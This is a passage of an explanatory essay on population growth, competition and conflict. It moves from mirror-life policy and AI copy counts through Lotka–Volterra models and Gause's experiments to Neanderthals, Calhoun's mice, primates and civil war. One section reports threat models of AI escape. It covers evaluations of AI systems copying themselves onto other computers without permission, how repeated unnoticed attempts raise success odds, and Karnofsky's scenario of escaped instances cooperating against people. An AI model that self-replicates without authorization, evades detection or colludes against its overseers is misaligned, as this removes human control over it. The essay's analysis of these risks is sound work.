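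Scientists and governments have responded unusually early to the risks of mirror life. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a research funder, said it would not support attempts to make mirror organisms, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. In a March 2026 brief, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low, United Nations University reports. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium, and in July 2026 the United States prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

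These measures have gaps. No international law forbids making mirror life, and restrictions on public funding do not cover most private work. It is also unclear whether anyone is still trying to make it. The two writers in Think Global Health said in 2025 that they knew of no scientist with that long-term goal, but *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of making a viable mirror cell. Those laboratories may have since dropped it.

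Kalra and colleagues argue that prevention has to start before anyone creates the first mirror organism, because containment might become impossible once an experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work with other scientific powers, especially China, and to commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects that others are. They consider secrecy unworkable and destabilizing, and they warn that cooperating only with allies could set off the competition that everyone needs to avoid.

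People disagree more about where the restrictions should begin. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they can be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. More than 20 approved drugs already contain at least one right-handed amino acid. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, therefore calls for a clear distinction between mirror components and anything that can copy itself. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva science foundation GESDA, preferred a few narrow red lines to sweeping rules at a 2026 panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*. He also warned about public stories that go beyond what the science supports. The Singapore researchers suggest increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a cell that can reproduce.

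### AI instances on existing computers

Unlike nanomachines and mirror bacteria, AI systems already exist, and copying one mostly means moving a large file. A one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to send over a connection of ten gigabits per second, which is close to the copying time of Drexler's assembler. But the file becomes an AI instance only when it runs on a computer, and the chips and electricity that one instance uses are not available to another.

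The number of instances that can run at once is therefore

*N = C / c*

where *C* is the computing power available, in operations per second, and *c* is what each instance needs. Copying a file changes neither. Once the available computers are full, the number of instances can grow only as fast as people, or machines, add chips or find ways to run the model on fewer of them.

Holden Karnofsky made a well-known estimate of *N* in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He imagined that a company had developed an AI system around 2036 that could do more or less any intellectual task a person can do remotely. Based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training the system would take 10^30 operations and running it would take 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million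 years), or about 300 million copies for a year each. He compared that number of copies to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The estimate is a projection from 2022 about a system that did not exist then, and it is sensitive to both assumptions. If each instance needed ten times as much computing power, the same budget would support only 30 million. Even if these figures are wrong, whoever can train the first copy can probably run a great many more, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running it.

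Karnofsky expected the population to grow from there. The instances could earn money to rent more hardware, which raises *C*, and do research on running AI more efficiently, which lowers *c*. If *C* doubled and *c* halved every year, the number of instances would quadruple every year and grow about a thousandfold in five years. Yearly doubling of *C* is plausible, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has recently been doubling in less than a year.

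Electricity supply would eventually constrain growth. A current AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second and uses about a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. At that rate, one of Karnofsky's instances needs 100 watts, and 300 million need 30 gigawatts, about the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, enough for 35 billion instances if they used all of it. A population of 300 million that doubled every year would reach that number in about seven years. More efficient chips would delay this, but the population would still need more power stations to keep doubling.

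So far, this section has covered only copies that people run for profit. An AI system might also copy itself onto other computers without permission. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simplified versions of the skills this would require, and reported that success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute cautioned that these results did not show that a model could copy itself in real conditions.

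That caution is reasonable. If copying required five separate tasks and a model had a 60% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. But if it could make 50 independent attempts without anyone noticing, it would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate is therefore reassuring only if people notice failed attempts and respond to them. The scores are also from 2025, and such a large increase within two years suggests they will soon be out of date.

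Even if one unauthorized copy succeeds, the population will grow only if copies reproduce faster than they are removed, as with mirror bacteria. If each copy makes an average of two more before someone deletes it, the population grows exponentially, but if the average is 0.9, the population shrinks. Growth depends heavily on how easily the copies can find computers to run on.

Karnofsky pointed out that running very few AI systems may not make the world safer. An AI that escaped would have little competition for server space, and anyone who could rent or break into enough computers could run a large population. If most of the world's computing power were already used for AI, an escaped system would have less room to grow. But the systems already running would be the larger population, and in his scenario they might cooperate with each other against people.

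### Machines that build machines

The limits on AI instances are much less firm if machines can build chips, power stations and more machines like themselves. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought, describes three stages of the resulting growth. In the first, AI directs human workers, and physical output might increase tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year using current physical technology. In the third, tiny machines like Drexler's might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

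If a million robots doubled in number every year, they would reach ten billion in a little more than 13 years. If they doubled every week, they would get there in about three months. Machines doubling every year would reach the limits on waste heat within decades, even if they started out using a small fraction of the energy people use today.

Nobody has built a system like this, so a doubling time of one year is an estimate of what is possible, assuming that AI can do all of the thinking. One objection is that important parts of the economy take a long time to build, such as chip plants, which now take several years. Growth could still be fast, because one plant can help to equip many others at the same time. If each plant took three years to build and could equip ten more, the number of plants would double about every 11 months.

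A missing part would be a more serious obstacle. A replicator has to obtain everything it is made of, which engineers call the problem of closure. Freitas raised the same issue about sulphur in nanomachines. Suppose robots could make 99% of the mass of a new robot but needed people to make the other 1%, perhaps advanced chips. However fast the robots worked, they could never build more than 100 times the mass of the parts people supplied. Their numbers might double quickly at first, but production could then grow only as fast as the supply of those parts, and people could halt it by refusing to make them.

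## When two populations share a limit, must one disappear?

In the 1920s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently worked out equations for species that affect one another's numbers. Their equations for competition apply the logistic model to two populations at once:

*dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K₁)*

*dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + bN₁)/K₂)*

Each population has its own size *N*, growth rate *r* and carrying capacity *K*. The competition coefficients, *a* and *b*, measure how much of a population's resources one member of the rival population uses, relative to one of its own members. If *b* is 0.5, two members of population 1 use as much of population 2's resources as one member of population 2 does.

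### When both populations survive

Suppose population 1 has filled the environment, so that *N₁ = K₁*, and a few members of population 2 arrive. Since *N₂* is close to zero, the second equation becomes

*dN₂/dt ≈ r₂N₂(1 − bK₁/K₂)*

The newcomers increase if *bK₁ < K₂*. By the same argument, a few members of population 1 can increase where population 2 is established if *aK₂ < K₁*. If both conditions hold, the populations coexist, because each starts growing again whenever it becomes rare. They settle at the sizes that make both brackets zero:

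*N₁ = (K₁ − aK₂)/(1 − ab)* and *N₂ = (K₂ − bK₁)/(1 − ab)*

If only one population can grow when rare, it eventually replaces the other. If neither can, the one established first usually keeps the other out.

The growth rates *r₁* and *r₂* do not appear in either condition. In this model, a population that doubles every day can coexist indefinitely with one that doubles every century. Faster growth helps a population reach its final size sooner and can decide the winner when neither population can invade the other. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the carrying capacities and competition coefficients.

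In this example, a large population has a carrying capacity of 1,000 and a small one has a carrying capacity of 100. Each member of the small population slows the large population's growth as much as one of the large population's own members does, so *a* = 1. The table shows what happens as *b*, the effect of each member of the large population on the small one's growth, increases.

| Cost to the small population (*b*) | Final size of the large population | Final size of the small population |
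|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 918 | 82 |
| 0.05 | 947 | 53 |
| 0.08 | 978 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0 |

At 0.05, the populations coexist, but the small one loses almost half its members. At 0.1, the small one disappears because the large one has so many members, even though each of them takes only a tenth as much from the small population as one of its own members would.

The large population could also eliminate the small one without each member taking more. If the large population's carrying capacity doubled to 2,000 while *b* stayed at 0.05, *bK₁* would be 100 and the small population would again disappear. The same could happen with any population that keeps finding ways to support more members, as people have done with farming and as AI systems might do with power stations. For its neighbour to survive, such a population would have to reduce what each member takes from that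 neighbour as it grows.

### What the model leaves out

The equations treat carrying capacities and competition coefficients as constants, but real populations can change what they eat, move away or evolve. The equations also assume that everyone mixes evenly, so there are no refuges. They allow fractions of an individual, whereas a real population of 22 might die out after one bad winter.

The equations also don't specify how one population harms the other. Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020) point out in *gauseR* that Lotka–Volterra models make no specific assumptions about mechanism. A coefficient of 0.05 could describe a population that eats its neighbour's food or one that chases its neighbour away from it. We can therefore use the model to work out when a population disappears, but not whether there was a war.

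The result about growth rates also depends on an assumption, which is that nothing except crowding limits either population. Suppose storms or disease also remove members of both populations at a rate *m*. Subtracting *mN* from each equation has the same effect on the outcome as replacing each carrying capacity *K* with

*K(1 − m/r)*

The growth rate now matters, because a slow-growing population takes longer to replace its losses. In the example above, let *r* be 1 per year for the large population and 0.1 for the small one, and let both lose members at a rate of 6% a year. The effective carrying capacities fall to 940 and 40. With *b* at 0.05, 940 members of the large population use as much of the environment's capacity as 47 members of the small one, which is more than the 40 it can now support. The small population therefore dies out, although it would have survived without the losses.

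Random good and bad years can do the same. In *Coexistence and extinction in stochastic Lotka–Volterra systems with Volterra–Lyapunov stable interactions*, Ramirez Osorio (2026) proves that, for a broad class of these models, this environmental noise affects which species survive only by lowering each species' growth rate by half the variance of the noise. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points a year would have the same effect as the 6% loss. But noise can also help a species survive. In one of the paper's examples, noise that harms only a top predator reduces its numbers, which allows a third species to live alongside two others.

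Slow growth is therefore safe in a calm environment but risky in a harsh one. People reproduce slowly compared with bacteria or copied software, so frequent disasters that hit all populations equally would put people at a disadvantage, even if their rivals took no more from them than before.

### Gause's experiments

Gause, whose experiment Bardi used as a parallel for people and AI, designed his cultures to test Lotka and Volterra's mathematics. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), he describes growing *Paramecium aurelia* and the larger *Paramecium caudatum* in small tubes at 26°C. Both ate the same bacteria, which could not multiply in the salt solution he used. He replaced the solution and the bacteria every day, so the food supply stayed constant. Each day he also stirred the tube, removed a tenth of the liquid, counted the animals in it and threw them away.

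*P. aurelia* reached a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* reached 64 when each was grown alone on the smaller of two food supplies. Gause concluded that *P. caudatum* needed 1.64 times as much food as the same volume of *P. aurelia*. When he grew them together, there were about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum* on the fifth day. Together they needed as much food as 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly what the tube could support. From then on, one species could grow only if the other shrank, and *P. aurelia* eventually replaced *P. caudatum* completely.

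Gause's experiment is the most famous demonstration of competitive exclusion, but his figures do not show that *P. aurelia* won by using food more efficiently. He calculated the competition coefficients from the two carrying capacities, so both conditions for coexistence come out as exact ties (1.64 × 64 ≈ 105 and 0.61 × 105 ≈ 64). On food consumption alone, the model predicts no winner. Gause thought that his daily sampling decided the contest. It killed a tenth of each species, and *P. aurelia* grew back faster (1.12 per day compared with 0.79), each time taking a little of *P. caudatum*'s share of the food.

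Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* describes a different outcome when Gause grew *P. caudatum* with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, in tubes that contained both bacteria and yeast. The two species coexisted. *P. caudatum* fed mainly on bacteria floating in the liquid, while *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast cells.

The result can depend on the conditions even with the same two species. In other experiments, reported in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found that *P. caudatum* grew faster than *P. aurelia*, but *P. aurelia* withstood waste products better. Gause attributed the different result in his earlier tubes to the bacteria he had used as food, whose waste slowed the growth of *P. caudatum*. He expected *P. caudatum* to win when the two competed for food and *P. aurelia* to win where waste accumulated.

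Later experiments have produced more pairs that coexist. In *Coexistence via Resource Partitioning Fails to Generate an Increase in Community Function*, DeLong and Vasseur (2012) grew *P. aurelia* with another single-celled animal, *Colpidium striatum*, on one species of bacteria. After two weeks, both were still present and showed little sign of decline. *P. aurelia* ate more of the larger bacteria and *Colpidium* more of the smaller ones, so they partly divided what looked like a single food. Two weeks is a short time, but all the tubes settled at nearly the same mixture, which suggests a stable balance. DeLong and Vasseur also found seven other cases of coexistence in earlier studies of protists, including one between *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, which could not live together in Gause's tubes.

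Mühlbauer and colleagues used modern software to fit the Lotka–Volterra equations to Gause's data and found a close match. The model could not reproduce the irregular cycles in the numbers of predatory and plant-eating mites living on a grid of oranges. A stirred tube meets the model's assumptions much better than most places do.

### Complete and incomplete competitors

In 1960 the ecologist Garrett Hardin summed up the principle of competitive exclusion as "complete competitors cannot coexist." To explain it, he imagined a bank with two customers, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half of each account. The customer with the higher rate eventually owns practically everything.

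The halving in Hardin's bank, like the sampling in Gause's tubes, takes the same proportion from both sides, so even a tiny difference in growth accumulates. But if the two customers start with equal savings, the luckier one will need about 47,000 years to own 99% of the money. Competitive exclusion can therefore be certain in a model but too slow to matter, because conditions would change many times before it was complete.

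The word "complete" limits the principle to populations that need the same things in the same way. The principle is hard to refute by observation, because a defender can probably find some difference between any two species that coexist. It cannot establish that people and a population of machines must exclude each other unless they are complete competitors. Their needs overlap, since both use land and energy, but people need food, water and a mild climate, whereas machines need electricity, metals and somewhere to release heat.

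Peter Chesson, another ecologist, proposed in 2000 a more general way to think about coexistence. He distinguished between how much two species overlap in what limits them and how large an advantage one has over the other. In the notation used here, the overlap is

*ρ = √(ab)*

and the competitive advantage of population 1 is

*A = (K₁/K₂)√(b/a)*

The populations coexist if *A* is greater than *ρ* and less than 1/*ρ*, which is equivalent to the two conditions above. The less they overlap, the larger an advantage one can have without excluding the other. When the overlap is almost complete, *ρ* is close to 1 and a slight advantage is enough to exclude a competitor. In the example with *b* = 0.05, the overlap is 0.22 and the large population's advantage is 2.2, well below 1/*ρ*, which is 4.5. At *b* = 0.1, *A* and 1/*ρ* are both 3.2, so the populations can no longer coexist.

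Species can reduce overlap in ways other than using different food. Two plants can coexist if they do well in different years and their seeds survive the bad ones. A weak competitor can last if it is better at reaching empty ground. Diseases and predators that specialize in one species can help its rivals, since they spread more easily when that species is common. In all these cases, a species has an advantage when it is rare, which keeps it from disappearing.

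Chesson's approach helps to explain why a forest can hold hundreds of kinds of trees that all need light, water and nitrogen. It is less reassuring for a population facing a rival whose carrying capacity keeps rising. If their needs overlap at all, a big enough advantage for the rival makes coexistence impossible. Both sides in the wider dispute therefore need to address how far the needs of people and their rivals overlap and how much larger the rival population could become.

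### Introduced species

People have carried thousands of species to places where they had never lived. Many of these newcomers grew exponentially for a time and took food, light or space from the species already there. If sharing a limit usually meant one population had to disappear, biologists should have a long list of native species lost to competition.

Two populations that share a limit can both survive. In a 2003 review, the ecologist Mark Davis found few cases in which competition from an introduced species had driven a long-established one extinct. He thought introduced predators and diseases were a greater danger, particularly on islands and in other isolated places. In 2008, Dov Sax and Steven Gaines described the same contrast between plants and animals on islands. New Zealand had about 2,000 native plant species and a similar number of introduced ones growing wild, yet only three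 native plants were known to have died out. But introduced predators had eliminated many native island animals.

The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. In Hawaii, introduced mosquitoes spread avian malaria among birds that had little resistance to it. Continents offer more protection, but introduced species have caused heavy losses there too. An introduced fungus killed billions of chestnut trees in North America, although the species survives, mostly as sprouts from old roots. Australia has lost more than 20 mammal species since Europeans arrived, and introduced cats and foxes were a major cause.

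In 2023, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES estimated that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions worldwide and were the only cause of 16%. About 90% of the extinctions it attributed mainly to invasive species had happened on islands. Competition was among the most common harms it recorded. Together with the earlier reviews, this suggests that competition often reduces the numbers of native species but seldom drives them extinct.

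One reason is that a competitor usually takes only part of what a native species needs, and it is rarely better everywhere. But a predator that can live on several kinds of prey can keep hunting one of them until none are left. Gause saw that even a predator with only one kind of prey could do this in a small enough space. When he added the hunter *Didinium* to tubes of *Paramecium*, it ate them all and then starved. But if the tube had sediment where some prey could hide, the predators died out and the *Paramecium* recovered. Small islands have fewer hiding places than continents, and many of their animals evolved without predators to hide from.

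Competition can also be difficult to separate from disease. Grey squirrels from North America have replaced native red squirrels in most of England and Wales. Greys compete with reds for food, but they also carry a virus that usually kills reds and rarely harms greys. Reds disappear much faster where the virus is present. Greys have also replaced reds in parts of Italy where the virus is absent, so competition alone can eliminate a local population. Red squirrels still live across much of Europe and Asia.

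The record of introduced species is strong evidence against the claim that one of two competitors must disappear, but it is weaker evidence about the distant future. Most introductions are only a few centuries old, and some native plants may be declining towards extinction over a much longer period. Introduced species also have limited ways to increase their advantage, whereas a population with technology might keep raising its own carrying capacity, for example by irrigating deserts, and start using resources it once left to others. People have done both, and at least one other kind of human that was alive when they spread across Europe has since died out.

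### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. According to *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025), modern humans had spread throughout Eurasia by about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. The timing makes competition an obvious possible cause. The two populations hunted many of the same animals and were far more alike than people and machines would be.

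Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined archaeological sites with simulations of past climates to work out where Neanderthals and modern humans could have lived. They found that the two populations used similar environments and that climate change did not explain why the Neanderthals' range contracted in south-western Europe. They concluded that modern humans had pushed the Neanderthals out as they expanded. Axel Timmermann's 2020 computer model, which simulated the two populations spreading, competing and interbreeding as the climate changed, supported this conclusion. It produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

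Climate may still have weakened the Neanderthals. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) estimates that the area with a suitable climate shrank for tens of thousands of years before they disappeared. But they had survived at least two earlier periods when it was about as small, roughly 153,000 and 270,000 years ago. Modern humans were not spreading across Europe then, which is consistent with competition but does not prove it.

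Other models leave out competition. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, started from evidence that Neanderthal populations were already small. Small populations suffer from inbreeding and from bad luck, such as a run of mostly male births. They can also suffer from Allee effects, in which each member has fewer surviving children because there are too few others to provide mates or help. Vaesen and colleagues found that these problems might have been enough to cause extinction, even if Neanderthals had been as capable as modern humans and had never competed with them.

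Physical evidence supports part of this account. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (2019) reports signs of inbreeding in one group. In 2024, researchers published the genome of a late Neanderthal, nicknamed Thorin, from Grotte Mandrin in France. Thorin's lineage had apparently spent about 50,000 years without exchanging genes with other Neanderthals, although some lived fairly close by. These finds show that some Neanderthal groups, though not necessarily all, were small and isolated, so losing a few members could have been serious.

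In 2017 Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being better at anything. In their model, bands of both kinds are equally likely to die out, and a band of either kind may take the empty place. In a closed territory, chance would decide which kind survived. But modern humans kept arriving from Africa, so more could come if they died out in Europe. Neanderthals had no population elsewhere to replenish them, so they were bound to disappear eventually.

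Interbreeding could have had a similar effect without anyone dying early or going hungry. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* proposes that repeated small migrations of modern humans gradually replaced Neanderthal genes. If newcomers provide 0.5% of the parents in every 25-year generation, the original population contributes only 0.995^400, or about 13%, of the ancestry of its descendants after 10,000 years, and about 2% after 20,000 years.

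We know some mixing occurred because most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still have between 1% and 2% Neanderthal DNA. Two genetic studies in 2024 dated most of the mixing to between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. But the fact that the populations mixed does not show how much mixing contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. Absorption is also impossible between populations that cannot interbreed, such as people and machines.

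These explanations are hard to tell apart because a very small disadvantage can eliminate a population over thousands of years. If a population of 10,000 shrinks by 0.2% a year, it will be gone in about 4,600 years. The cause could be slightly worse hunting, slightly lower fertility or slightly more accidents, and archaeologists cannot measure differences that small in people who lived 40,000 years ago. Several causes may also have worked together. Competition that reduced the Neanderthals' numbers would have made inbreeding and bad luck more dangerous, and a population already small would have been easier to replace.

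Experts disagree about how much competition contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (2021) reports a survey of 216 researchers, most of whom considered demographic factors such as small population size the main cause. They disagreed much more about the roles of competition and the environment. According to *Living on the edge* (2019), some prehistorians also dispute that the first modern humans in Europe had superior abilities.

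The Neanderthals' disappearance therefore cannot show that competition must eliminate one of two similar populations, though it does show that a widespread human population that had long survived changes in climate can disappear within a few thousand years of a newcomer's arrival. *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?* (2017) lists war among the proposed causes, alongside competition, climate and disease, but there is little direct evidence of war. A Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a rib wound that may have come from a light spear thrown by a modern human, but it could also have come from an accident or another Neanderthal.

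## Do crowding and scarcity lead to fighting?

Crowding and scarcity are different, though arguments about population growth often treat them as the same thing. A population is crowded when each member has little space, and it faces scarcity when there is too little for everyone to live on. Commuters on a full train are crowded but not starving. The reindeer that starved on St Matthew Island had more than five hectares each, so they faced scarcity without being crowded.

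The difference between crowding and scarcity matters for the modern claim, because a growing population of AI systems would compete with people for electricity, land and materials more than it would crowd them. But the most famous evidence that population growth ends in violence comes from animals that had plenty to eat.

### Calhoun's mice

In 1968 the psychologist John B. Calhoun put four pairs of healthy mice into a predator-free pen, which he called Universe 25, at the US National Institute of Mental Health. *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* (Gwizdałła and Duś, 2026) describes the pen as a square with sides of 2.57 metres, walls too high for the mice to escape over, and enough food for about 9,500 mice.

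The first litter arrived on day 104. There were 620 mice on day 315 and about 2,200 by around day 600. Each mouse then had about 30 square centimetres of floor, two thirds the area of a bank card, although the mice could also use the nest boxes and part of the walls. No mouse born after that survived for long. At a later count there were 27 mice, all at least 987 days old, and by spring 1973 there were none, according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute.

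Calhoun (1973), in *From Mice to Men*, attributes the decline to a breakdown of social life. Because so few mice died early, far more young than usual grew up and tried to join groups that had no place for them. Territorial males wore themselves out driving the newcomers away. Nursing females took over the defence and became so aggressive that they also attacked their own young. Many surviving young left the nest early, and whenever they approached another mouse, a third tended to get in the way. Most of the last generation never learned to court or mate. These mice ate, slept and groomed, and Calhoun called them "the beautiful ones" because they had no scars.

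The mice fought a lot, and the fighting killed many pups, but the adults stopped breeding and died of old age rather than wiping each other out. Even if people were exactly like these mice, the experiment would be evidence for extinction through failed reproduction rather than conflict.

In a passage quoted by the podcast The Disappearing Spoon, Calhoun saw "no logical reason" why a similar sequence of events should not lead to human extinction. But he expected the human sequence to start differently, with a rise in fertility. Limiting family size requires complicated ideas, he argued, and crowding would damage people's ability to think them through. He cited a study of Chicago in which fertility was higher in crowded conditions. Since then, cities have grown enormously while fertility has fallen in most of the world (the demographic transition again), the opposite of what he predicted.

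It is also unclear whether crowding caused the collapse even in mice. The essay *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?* lists reasons for doubt. Calhoun published little data, and nobody knows how many of his earlier colonies collapsed. Disease can cause infertility and spreads easily in a dense, unsterilized colony. The mice were probably from an inbred strain, and they all descended from eight founders, so harmful mutations could have built up. Calhoun did not run the experiments that would have separated these explanations, such as raising the last pups in a healthy colony.

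Two similar experiments, though not exact repetitions of Universe 25, suggest that its ending was unusual. In 1966 Alexander Kessler started with 16 pairs of mice from four strains and reached an even higher density, with less than 20 square centimetres per mouse. Fertility fell and many newborns died, but the population levelled off instead of collapsing, and mice that he moved to roomier quarters could breed. In 1971 Hammock found that the colony in his main experiment stopped growing at a low density and recovered whenever some mice were removed. Gwizdałła and Duś also had trouble reproducing Universe 25 when they simulated its growth phase. Only a few dozen of several thousand runs came close to Calhoun's numbers on day 315, and some simulated colonies died out early.

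The stories of killing and cannibalism come from Calhoun's earlier work with rats. The rats crowded around a central feeding area, where many could not reach the dispensers, although there was food elsewhere in the room. In *Frans de Waal on the human primate*, de Waal attributes the violence to competition for concentrated food. Calhoun had already worked with people who deliberately created real scarcity. *The Suicidal Animal*, a history of research on animal self-destruction, describes their rat-control project at Johns Hopkins University, which restricted food, water and nesting sites to increase competition, violence and deaths.

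### Crowded monkeys and apes

Primates are a better guide to people than mice are, and they have ways of reducing tension. Judge and De Waal (1993), in *Conflict avoidance among rhesus monkeys*, contrast two models. In the density model, aggression rises as space shrinks. In the coping model, animals crowded for a long time limit aggression by grooming and appeasing each other more.

In *Coping with Crowding* (2000), de Waal, Aureli and Judge tested whether crowding leads to fighting among 122 rhesus monkeys at three American sites. All the groups received food and veterinary care, and most had lived together for years. The monkeys with the most room, on an island off South Carolina, had about 2,000 times as much space each as those in the most crowded pens. Males were no more aggressive in the pens, and they groomed females more. Females fought more, both with relatives and with members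 of other families. But they also groomed and appeased members of other families more, with whom fights are most likely to escalate.

At the Arnhem zoo in the Netherlands, a chimpanzee colony spent the winter in a building with a twentieth as much space as its summer island. Aggression rose only slightly, while grooming and friendly greetings became more common. Among more than 100 chimpanzees at a research centre in Atlanta, some groups had a tenth as much space as others, but there was no measurable difference in aggression.

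Crowded chimpanzees showed signs of stress even when they kept the peace. Those that could hear noisy neighbours had higher levels of a stress hormone, though crowding without the noise had no such effect. Aureli and de Waal (1997), in *Inhibition of social behavior in chimpanzees under high-density conditions*, found more scratching and yawning, both signs of anxiety, in chimpanzees that were avoiding conflict by interacting less. They thought avoidance would probably work only for a short time. Aureli, Veenema and van Eck (1993), in *Coping with short-term crowding in long-tailed macaques*, found that the macaques also became less active when briefly crowded. Mild aggression increased, and grooming fell.

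Crowding can affect aggression. In a review of the 17 best-designed primate studies, de Waal and colleagues found that aggression rose with density in 11. Their article's title is fair in saying that primates cope with crowding, because coping implies that crowding is still a problem. They end by warning that "crowding combined with scarcity of resources is something else", which they could not test because their animals were all well fed.

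Human murder rates didn't fit the density model either, as homicide had no significant relationship with population density across countries. The Netherlands was 13 times as densely populated as the United States but had an eighth of its homicide rate. Countries differ in so many other ways that these figures could hide a weak effect, but a strong one would be hard to miss.

### Killings among wild chimpanzees

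Zoos and research centres also keep groups apart. Wild chimpanzees live in communities that defend territories and sometimes kill their neighbours. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues combined records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities, covering up to five decades. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees and only one, a suspected case, by bonobos. Observers saw 58 of the chimpanzee killings and inferred or suspected the rest. Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are.

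The best predictors of killings among chimpanzees were the number of adult males in a community and the density of the population. Some anthropologists had blamed the killings on people, who feed chimpanzees and cut down their forests, but the amount of human disturbance did not predict where killings happened. About two thirds of the killings were between communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victim eight to one.

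This is evidence for a link between density and lethal violence in a close relative of humans. It is consistent with the calm behaviour in zoos, since density can bring hostile groups into contact more often without making members of the same group attack each other. The link also makes sense because eight chimpanzees can kill one with little danger to themselves and might gain food or land by doing so.

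At Ngogo in Uganda, a large chimpanzee community killed many of its neighbours over a decade and then, in 2009, took over land that enlarged its territory by 22%. At Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, males from one community killed the males of a smaller one that had split off from it, until the smaller community no longer existed. Competition between groups can therefore destroy one of them completely, but the species survived because the winning group did.

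Even among apes, density alone does not determine whether neighbours fight. Bonobos have similar bodies and brains to chimpanzees, and their communities also live next to each other and share limited fruit. Yet they respond very differently to their neighbours, often meeting peacefully and sometimes feeding together. Researchers have proposed several reasons, including alliances between females and more reliable food, but too few bonobo communities have been studied well enough to choose between these explanations.

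### Population growth and civil war

It is hard to tell whether population growth causes war by comparing countries that grow quickly with those that do not. Poverty may increase both births and violence, and war changes population size by killing people and driving them abroad. A 2020 study by Daron Acemoglu, Leopoldo Fergusson and Simon Johnson avoided part of this problem.

Penicillin, new vaccines and the insecticide DDT spread around the world from the 1940s, and deaths from infectious diseases fell sharply. Countries where these diseases had killed the most people benefited most, and their populations then grew faster. Most of the inventions came from elsewhere, so their timing had little to do with politics in the countries that benefited. The economists used each country's death rates in 1940 and the dates of the medical advances to predict its later population growth. They then checked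 whether countries with more predicted growth also had more conflict.

The population of the average country in the sample roughly doubled between 1940 and 1980. The economists estimated that growth of this size led to about four more years of civil war in the 1980s than in the 1940s. They thought competition for scarce resources in poor countries was the probable reason.

This is a large effect and the strongest evidence in this section that human population growth can lead to war. But many of the countries with the most infectious disease in 1940 were poor, some had recently been colonies, and several became battlegrounds of the Cold War, which could also explain the fighting. The result held up when the economists allowed for different trends in different kinds of countries, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Fewer childhood deaths also mean more young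 adults later, and a country can have trouble with unemployed young men even if it has enough land and food.

Other studies have found weaker links or links that appear only under certain conditions. In 2005 Henrik Urdal, a Norwegian political scientist, examined armed conflicts within countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries with either fast population growth or little farmland per person did not have a higher risk of conflict in general, but countries with both had a somewhat higher risk. A year later he reported that countries with an unusually large share of young adults were more prone to conflict, which supports the explanation based on age.

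In 2010 the economist Markus Brückner reported that in 37 African countries between 1981 and 2004, a population 5% larger raised the risk of civil conflict by about six percentage points. He used droughts to estimate the effect of population size. The effect seems enormous, and droughts can also cause fighting directly by ruining harvests, so his estimate may partly reflect the effect of hunger rather than population size. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 experts on climate and conflict, who often disagreed in print, to judge the effect of climate, a related source of scarcity. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They considered poverty and weak governments much more important.

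Rwanda is the case that best fits the claim that crowding and scarcity lead to fighting. It was one of the most densely populated countries in Africa, and most people lived from small farms. In the 1994 genocide, the organizers tried to kill every Tutsi in the country. Marijke Verpoorten found in 2012 that more Tutsi had died in places that were densely populated and where young men had little chance of getting land. This suggests that scarcity made the killing worse. But scarcity cannot explain why the killing began in April 1994, during a civil war and hours after the president's plane was shot down, or why a group of politicians and officers chose to organize it. Other densely populated farming regions have had no genocide.

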